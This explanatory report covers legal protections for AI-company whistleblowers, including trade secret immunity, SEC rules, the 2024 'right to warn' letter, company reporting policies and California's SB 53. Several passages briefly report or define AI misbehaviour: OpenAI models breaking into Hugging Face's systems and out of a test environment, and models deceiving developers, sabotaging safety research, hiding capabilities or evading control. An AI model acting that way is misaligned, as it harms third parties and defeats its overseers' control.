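A whistleblower is more convincing with documents, but an AI developer's documents may contain trade secrets. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal.

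Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern employees' use of confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue an employee under the federal trade secrets law, but cannot recover legal fees or the extra damages that courts award for malicious conduct. Luskin (2024), who worked for Kohn's firm, reported in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* that the firm thought OpenAI's agreements might also have violated this law.

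Suppose an engineer has an internal test report showing that their employer misled investors about a model. The engineer can give it to the SEC in confidence, but has no immunity under this law for giving it to a journalist. The immunity also doesn't cover telling an official about a danger that breaks no law, or breaking into a computer system to get the document. Because the law refers only to liability under trade secret law, a company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

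OpenAI (2026) drew a similar line in a post introducing its revised policy, writing that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. The policy treats taking documents outside the company's computer systems as theft "unless protected by law." An employee must therefore work out what the law protects before copying anything, probably without being able to ask a colleague.

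### What the SEC could uncover about safety

An SEC investigation can produce much the same evidence as discovery. Once the agency opens a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath. They don't need an injured plaintiff, so a single employee's report could lead to subpoenas while a model is still in testing.

But securities law exists to protect investors. If a developer tells investors that it tests whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, then secretly stops, an employee can report a possible fraud. If the developer never promised the tests, or openly admits that it has stopped, the SEC has little to investigate, however dangerous the model is. In a fraud case, the agency would also have to show that the false statement was important to a reasonable investor, which could be hard if skipping the tests saved the company money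 and put mainly other people at risk. Even if the SEC won, the company could often comply afterward by describing its testing accurately instead of improving it.

Rule 21F-17(a) is similarly narrow. It protects communication with SEC staff, so a company can comply with it and still forbid employees from making its test results public. The SEC also doesn't automatically publish the evidence it collects. Its five-page order against Foot Locker covers only the contracts.

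Insiders would have more to report to the SEC if AI developers listed their shares on a stock exchange. Listed companies must regularly describe their major risks to investors, and insiders could compare those statements with what they have seen at work. Anthropic has filed a prospectus, and Mint reports that it is likely to list after the US midterm elections in November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Altman has since said that the company will stay private until it can make confident safety claims about its models.

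## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the public warnings that followed

On June 4, 2024, a few weeks before Kohn wrote to the SEC's chair, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked for the freedom to warn the public, which the SEC's rule does not offer, and called on developers to let their staff raise concerns about risk without fear of punishment.

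Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and the only named signatory still at either company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

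According to AIWI, Kokotajlo organized the group with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox report, represented them for free. He compared a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools.

### Why the signatories thought employees mattered

The signatories said AI companies know things outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work, and how serious the different risks are. Companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. The signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also doubted that special corporate structures would help. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the obvious example. It had fired Altman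 in November 2023 and lost most of its members when he returned five days later.

The signatories concluded that until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies accountable to the public. But the signatories said confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem, and ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help with risks that were still legal.

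This argument depends on the lack of government oversight. If regulators could demand a developer's test results, the public would rely less on employees, although someone might still have to tell the regulators which results to ask for.

### The four commitments

The signatories asked each company to make four promises:

1. It would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism of the company over risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits. OpenAI's exit agreements had done both. The promise covers only criticism related to risk, so a company could still stop a former employee from complaining about its pay.
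2. It would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators, and with an independent organization that has relevant expertise. Without some means of verifying the anonymity, a worried employee would have to take the company's word that nobody could trace the report.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. An engineer could write that the company rushes its testing, but could not publish the design of a model.
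4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed."

The promise about confidential information goes furthest, because it would protect people who break their contracts. The signatories therefore accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily. They agreed that employees should go public only after trying an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organization, unless their company has no such process, in which case they could go straight to the public.

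Suppose an engineer learns that their company released a model despite an alarming result in a test of whether it could help with biological weapons. If the company offers only a manager and an internal hotline, the letter would support the engineer in telling a journalist right away. If it has the full process, the engineer would have to report the result there and wait. A company that builds a good channel could therefore respond in private first.

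The signatories did not define "adequate" or "failed," or say who would decide. If a board considers the engineer's warning and rejects it, the board will think the process worked and the engineer may think it failed. The promise is also unclear about trade secrets. The signatories excluded them from open criticism but did not mention them in the promise about confidential information, and an unpublished test result could be both confidential and a trade secret.

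### What the signatories asserted and what they showed

The signatories cited statements by AI companies, governments and other experts to support their account of the dangers. They did not describe any specific safety failure, such as a hidden test result or a broken promise, and in the body of the letter they accused no company by name. They asked for conditions under which people could speak, and mostly left the disclosures themselves for later.

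Outsiders could check the signatories' claim about confidentiality agreements, at least for OpenAI, because Vox had published the documents. The signatories also wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," citing a history of cases across the industry, but they didn't identify any. Four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which is consistent with that fear but doesn't prove it was justified.

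Kokotajlo also told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first. In posts that VentureBeat summarized, he wrote that he had joined hoping the company would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but it never did. Budgets and staffing records could confirm or refute that claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his one specific complaint in the Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Another signatory, William Saunders, testified to the Senate that September.

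### Objections and replies

Platformer found the charges thin and complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions. It also offered the obvious reply that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. This reply has some force because OpenAI's exit release treated even staffing and operational procedures as proprietary, so a former employee who described a skipped test in general terms might have faced a lawsuit. But readers still can't tell whether a signatory is withholding details or has none to add.

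Companies also object that open disclosure would expose trade secrets, and OpenAI cites national security as a further reason for banning their disclosure. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of a security hole or a dangerous capability could help an attacker. The signatories had already conceded much of this point, because the letter's promise on open criticism protects trade secrets. The dispute is mainly over confidential information that would not help a competitor or an attacker, such as whether a team had enough time to finish its tests. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can keep this information private too.

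Some readers distrusted the signatories' motives. Platformer predicted that people would judge the letter by what they already thought of the AI safety movement, and several signatories had built careers in that movement. Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A researcher who has spent years worrying about AI may overestimate the danger. That matters when readers have only the researcher's judgment to go on, but much less when the researcher provides a document that others can check. The signatories' motives also have little bearing on the four promises, which would protect any employee with a concern about risk.

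OpenAI responded that staff could already speak up. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." She pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened that April, and to a new board safety committee. Google did not respond to reporters. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

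A hotline that sends reports back to the company also falls short of what the signatories wanted, and employees may not trust it. One anonymous insider quoted on AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. These are selected quotations, so they don't show how common such fears are.

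Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, doubted that the letter would achieve anything, telling TechRepublic that open letters from employees "alone don't amount to much" without public support. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements partly supports her. The company announced before the letter appeared that it would drop its non-disparagement clauses, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage for the change.

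### Which promises companies have adopted

The promise not to silence critics has had the most success. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements, except for mutual ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has scored companies on whether they state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. According to AIWI, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero. A zero means only that a company had published no such assurance, so a company could get one without silencing anyone.

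Companies have moved only partway toward the anonymous process. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, four months after the letter, and the first released version is marked "v.10.2024." AIWI's case study at one point dates the policy to April 2024, but that is when the hotline opened. OpenAI says the policy had existed internally long before it was published.

The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy on reporting concerns was three pages long. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI treated concerns about launches and other business decisions separately from misconduct and referred them to the teams responsible. An employee who thought a launch was unsafe might therefore have had to persuade the people who had planned it.

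In January 2026, OpenAI replaced this with a 13-page policy that makes "AI Safety Concerns" a separate category. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer and found that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also found that employees had no clear way to appeal, and that the compliance team's independence from executives was uncertain.

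AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But OpenAI's policy applies those deadlines only to reports of misconduct, including intentional breaches of its safety policies. If an employee reports that a model seems dangerous even though nobody has broken a rule, OpenAI promises only to tell them when the review has ended, and says the review is not "a formal investigation."

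The policy only partly meets the signatories' requests. It lets staff contact regulators freely but reach the board only indirectly. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous caller, but the policy gives employees no way to verify this. The policy also offers no route to an independent organization, since the "outside authorities" it lists are all government bodies.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models. Staff can report anonymously through third-party software to the executive in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that executive. Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well the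 system works, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers. By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies.

Even a good internal channel can be risky to use. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because most people start there, including about 75% of those whose reports succeeded at the SEC in 2021, and partly because employers can't easily retaliate against someone they don't know has complained.

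Recent arrangements with outside evaluators are the nearest thing to the independent organization. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

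The terms for one of those evaluators, Apollo Research, fall far short of a whistleblower channel. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would at least alert readers to a gap. But an employee who told Apollo about a skipped test could not be sure the public would ever hear of it. Koch (2026) and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under any voluntary system, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest."

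It is harder to judge from written policies whether a company has a culture of open criticism. Some OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company in 2026. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but glad that he was allowed to say so. In October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information, which all three dispute.

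Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly promised not to punish employees who reveal confidential information after other channels fail. OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect someone who goes to the media if an internal or official report did not lead to appropriate action in time, or if the danger is imminent. The letter's signatories proposed a similar sequence, but OpenAI describes this protection as a legal requirement in Europe and does not offer it to staff elsewhere.

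### The warnings of 2026

In the two years after the letter, insiders became much more willing to speak publicly, but mostly about how dangerous AI could become. In mid-February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit within about a week and warned of risks. The departures suggest serious disagreement, but readers can't tell from a resignation alone what the person saw at work.

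In July 2026, employees of the leading developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to pace AI development. They wanted the government to act on their fears, whereas the right to warn letter had asked companies to let people speak. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that she and 1,385 others had signed the petition. That is more than 100 times the number who signed the 2024 letter.

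Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. If she is about right, the concern extends well beyond a few dissidents. But the signatures express opinions, and many signatories may have formed theirs from the same public news and conversations, so 1,386 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,386 independent observations would be.

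Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September drew far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety and were "gambling with our lives." These are judgments, though from someone who had spent three years doing research at the two companies. He also made the factual claim that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

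Other insiders quickly supported that claim. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Irish Times reprint of a New York Times report based partly on interviews with a dozen employees across the industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Some staff also began to organize, and one group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments.

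The public therefore has good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but this adds less than it might seem to public knowledge of the companies' conduct. When Coxon explained his decision to quit, he cited the July attack, already public, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He described his change of mind as "mostly a gradual emotional thing," which is candid but doesn't give an investigator much to check.

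Skeptics have suspected that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Others call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. That is largely true of a 10% chance of extinction, which neither survival nor extinction would prove wrong, but people can check claims about how a company tests its models or prepares for a launch.

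David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, made claims of this more useful kind in an October 2026 article for The Atlantic. According to Financial Express, he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He saw the pace of launches directly, but how much care they needed is his judgment. He also called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry," a claim outsiders could test if every developer disclosed its incidents.

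Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment," OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted developers to put several layers of protection in place beforehand, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had paused some evaluations that summer, but only after its models had broken out of a test environment, which fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise. A litigant could test his claim about care by demanding the drafts of those 12 safety reports and comparing their dates with the launch schedules.

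## What California's SB 53 protects

The "right to warn" letter asked AI companies to promise not to punish staff for raising concerns about risk. California turned part of that request into law with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a grave danger to a manager or a government authority, even if the company has broken no law. It doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to the press.

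SB 53's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish information about how they manage the worst risks. The bill protects whistleblowers separately, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without disclosing it.

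### What the key terms mean

A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
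- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. LawAI points out that it also leaves out cases where a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, if no single incident passes the threshold. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs wouldn't count either, however much damage it did.

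A **critical safety incident** is any of four events. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, resulting in injury, death or property damage; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; and loss of control of a model, resulting in injury or death. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

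A **covered employee** is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The list of incidents therefore determines which employees are protected. It does not limit what they may report, though some critics have read it that way.

### How a retaliation claim works

An employee who wants to use section 1107.1 has to show that they are covered, but the definition is vague, and a court may have to decide whom it includes. LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety in some way. It could be read to include everyone in information security, since their job is partly to stop people from stealing model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

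Companies have to decide sooner which employees are covered, because they must notify those employees of their rights. They can either post a notice in the workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises companies to identify their covered employees. An employee who has acknowledged such a notice would have good evidence of being covered if the company later denied it.

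The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the transparency act. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the evidence gave them good reason for the belief.

Section 1107.1 protects reports to only a few recipients:

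- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. The law almost certainly means California's, because it lists federal authorities separately and lets employees use a hotline that the state's Attorney General runs. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority," a term the law doesn't define.

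The employer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a report, or adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents one. The ban on such policies and contracts would not clearly have outlawed OpenAI's old exit release, which let departing employees talk to government agencies and mainly stopped them from speaking publicly. SB 53 doesn't address restrictions on public speech.

In court, the employee has to show that unlawful retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in what the employer did (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The burden then moves to the employer, which needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a company dismisses a tester a week after her report and says that she kept missing deadlines. She can win the first step even if the deadlines were part of the reason.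 The company then has to show that it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her over the deadlines alone.

Before a final judgment, a judge can issue a temporary order, which might stop an employee's dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law. The judge must consider whether the employer's action would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. Under the current text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The employer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

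An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but section 1107.1 doesn't mention damages, back pay or reinstatement. Luskin expects litigation over what relief is available. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, assumes that employees can sue for damages, and LawAI agrees. The text gives this view some support because it adds its remedies to those in other laws. Luskin notes that California courts already allow claims over dismissals that violate public policy.

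The state can also fine an employer for retaliation, but LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation. The $1 million penalty elsewhere in SB 53 applies only to breaches of the transparency act. A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, or about $10,000 every ten minutes.

A lawsuit could worry the company more. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private individuals can't sue over breaches of the transparency act, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Unlike someone who fears a future catastrophe, a dismissed employee has already suffered an injury, so their case can reach discovery. If the company disputes that the employee had good reason for concern, its safety records become relevant. But SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, according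 to Luskin, so an employee who has signed one might have to argue the case in private.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. This requirement also covers reports of danger from a catastrophic risk where nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's general policy of January 2026 sets no deadline for updates on such reports.

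At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person but must still share it with the others. A chief executive accused of hiding a test result could therefore be left out while the rest of the board learned of the accusation. Sharing the reports would also make it harder for a company's leaders to claim later that they hadn't been told.

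The law doesn't define "reasonable," so a company might put its own legal team in charge of the channel, even though those lawyers work for the company and not for the person reporting. LawAI also expects that companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if only a few people can use the channel. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch and little evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

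### Protection for employees outside the covered group

California already had a whistleblower law covering employees in every industry, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer can't stop employees from reporting information to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also can't stop them from testifying before a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. The section also bans retaliation.

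SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who aren't covered, and the transparency act gives them much more to report. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach can report it under section 1102.5.

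For such violations, the older law, section 1102.5, protects employees better in some ways. They don't have to prove that their job is in the protected group or estimate how many people might die. They can report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, which is not on section 1107.1's list. Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting problems is part of an employee's job, which could help safety testers, whose employer might otherwise say they had only been doing routine work. Covered employees can use both laws.

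The older law does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. The law's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what a developer writes in its framework. The company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and it can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Employees have a clear violation to report if the company skips a specific test it promised to run, but much less to report if it promised only to test "as appropriate".

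### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early allegation under the new law involved GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's framework sorts models by how much they could contribute to severe harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars the release of a model rated "high" in any category until safeguards are in place. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating a model as high in cybersecurity for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards," although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

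The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thought that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards, specifically the ones meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents this as part of a pattern of companies setting aside their commitments when they want to release a model.

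OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

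The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Encode had sponsored SB 53 and so had an interest in seeing the state enforce it, but anyone can compare his reading with the published framework.

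Under SB 53, the question was whether OpenAI had broken California law; a year earlier, it would have been whether the company had kept a voluntary promise. An OpenAI engineer who knew the safeguards were missing could have taken the evidence to the Attorney General, and would have needed only reasonable cause to believe the framework required them. The engineer could have been protected even if a court later accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

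Outsiders could argue about the wording, but they couldn't see what had happened inside the company. An employee might know when OpenAI adopted its interpretation. The company's defense would look fairly good if staff had settled on it months earlier, and much worse if someone proposed it after noticing that the safeguards weren't ready. The timing could also matter legally, because SB 53 excuses a false statement about the framework if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The text has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

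The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over that attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," but the complaint's first page cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The Attorney General also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted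 messages. If the state's claims are accurate, an employee who knew which records existed could help it a great deal by telling it what to demand.

### Two engineers who see a skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer in California promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. It then releases one without the test to meet a launch date. The evaluation engineer who normally runs the test learns that her manager canceled it. A product engineer on the app's payment system sees a blank on the launch checklist where the result should be.

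The evaluation engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, since her job is to assess a catastrophic risk. She has good reason to think that the company has broken its framework, which violates the transparency act. She can report this to her manager's boss, to the Attorney General, or through the anonymous channel. She would have a harder time reporting the release as a catastrophic danger, because a missing test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. For that she would want evidence such as an earlier version of the model giving detailed, accurate help with a pathogen.

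The product engineer probably isn't covered by SB 53, but section 1102.5 protects him if he reports the violation to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority over him or the problem. His evidence is weaker than hers because the checklist might be out of date. He doesn't need to be certain, but a copy of the framework and a message confirming that nobody ran the test would make his belief much easier to defend. If the company had quietly amended its framework the week before, he might be wrong about the violation but still have had reasonable cause to report it.

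Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

| Change to the facts | Evaluation engineer | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The framework doesn't require the test, but early results were alarming | Protected if she reasonably believes that the danger meets the catastrophic-risk definition | Probably not protected, because no law requires the test |
| The framework doesn't require the test, but the company falsely tells the public that it ran it | Protected, because a materially false statement violates the transparency act | Protected for the same reason |
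| The engineer is an independent contractor | Not protected, unless a court decides that she is legally an employee | The same |
| The engineer tells only a journalist | Not protected by either section | The same |

### What legislators removed

SB 53's whistleblower protections were originally broader. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, SB 1047 would have protected almost everyone who worked on AI development, and early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, legislators rewrote dozens of lines and limited the new protections to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

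A legislative analysis from the following week, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes legislators had made to the bill in response to its opponents. They had dropped the protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They had also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use instead of disclosing them publicly.

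SB 53 does not protect contractors, which is a serious omission because developers often hire them to attack a model to find weaknesses or to run safety evaluations. LawAI notes that outside evaluators have no protection either. Someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee, but few people would risk their livelihood on that argument.

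Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. He feared that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. His concern is less convincing because SB 53 protects reports to managers and authorities, not leaks to journalists, and the state doesn't have to release those reports under its public records law. A contractor who runs safety tests has also already seen the trade secrets.

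It isn't clear who asked for each change. Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. The state senate supplied letters from opponents objecting to the early whistleblower provisions, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

### Where the critics are right

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency act, before anyone gets hurt. The Public Press misread the law when it reported that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, and marked it "Not protected" in a table comparing how laws treat earlier warnings. The newspaper treated the four critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but they only help define who is covered. Wiener was roughly correct when he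 told the newspaper that protection would apply "before or after" the harm.

Luskin makes a similar mistake when she objects that people shouldn't have to wait for such dramatic events before they can report concerns. She also lists only three of the four incidents, omitting a model's deception of its developer, the only one that requires no injury or damage.

The critics have a stronger case about the threshold for catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a problem would cause. The law requires a reasonable belief rather than proof, but an engineer may have excellent evidence that a model is getting better at hacking and still have no sensible way to estimate whether an attack would cost $100 million or $2 billion. LawAI, which is generally more favorable to the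 law, shares this concern, noting that employees who warned of 49 deaths might be unprotected, while New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

Federal whistleblower laws in some other industries also protect more people than SB 53 does. The Public Press found that the laws for aviation, cars and railroads cover contractors and let workers report safety hazards that break no law. Given these older laws, it is hard to accept Wiener's description of SB 53's protection for reporting lawful but dangerous practices as "a very bold new step."

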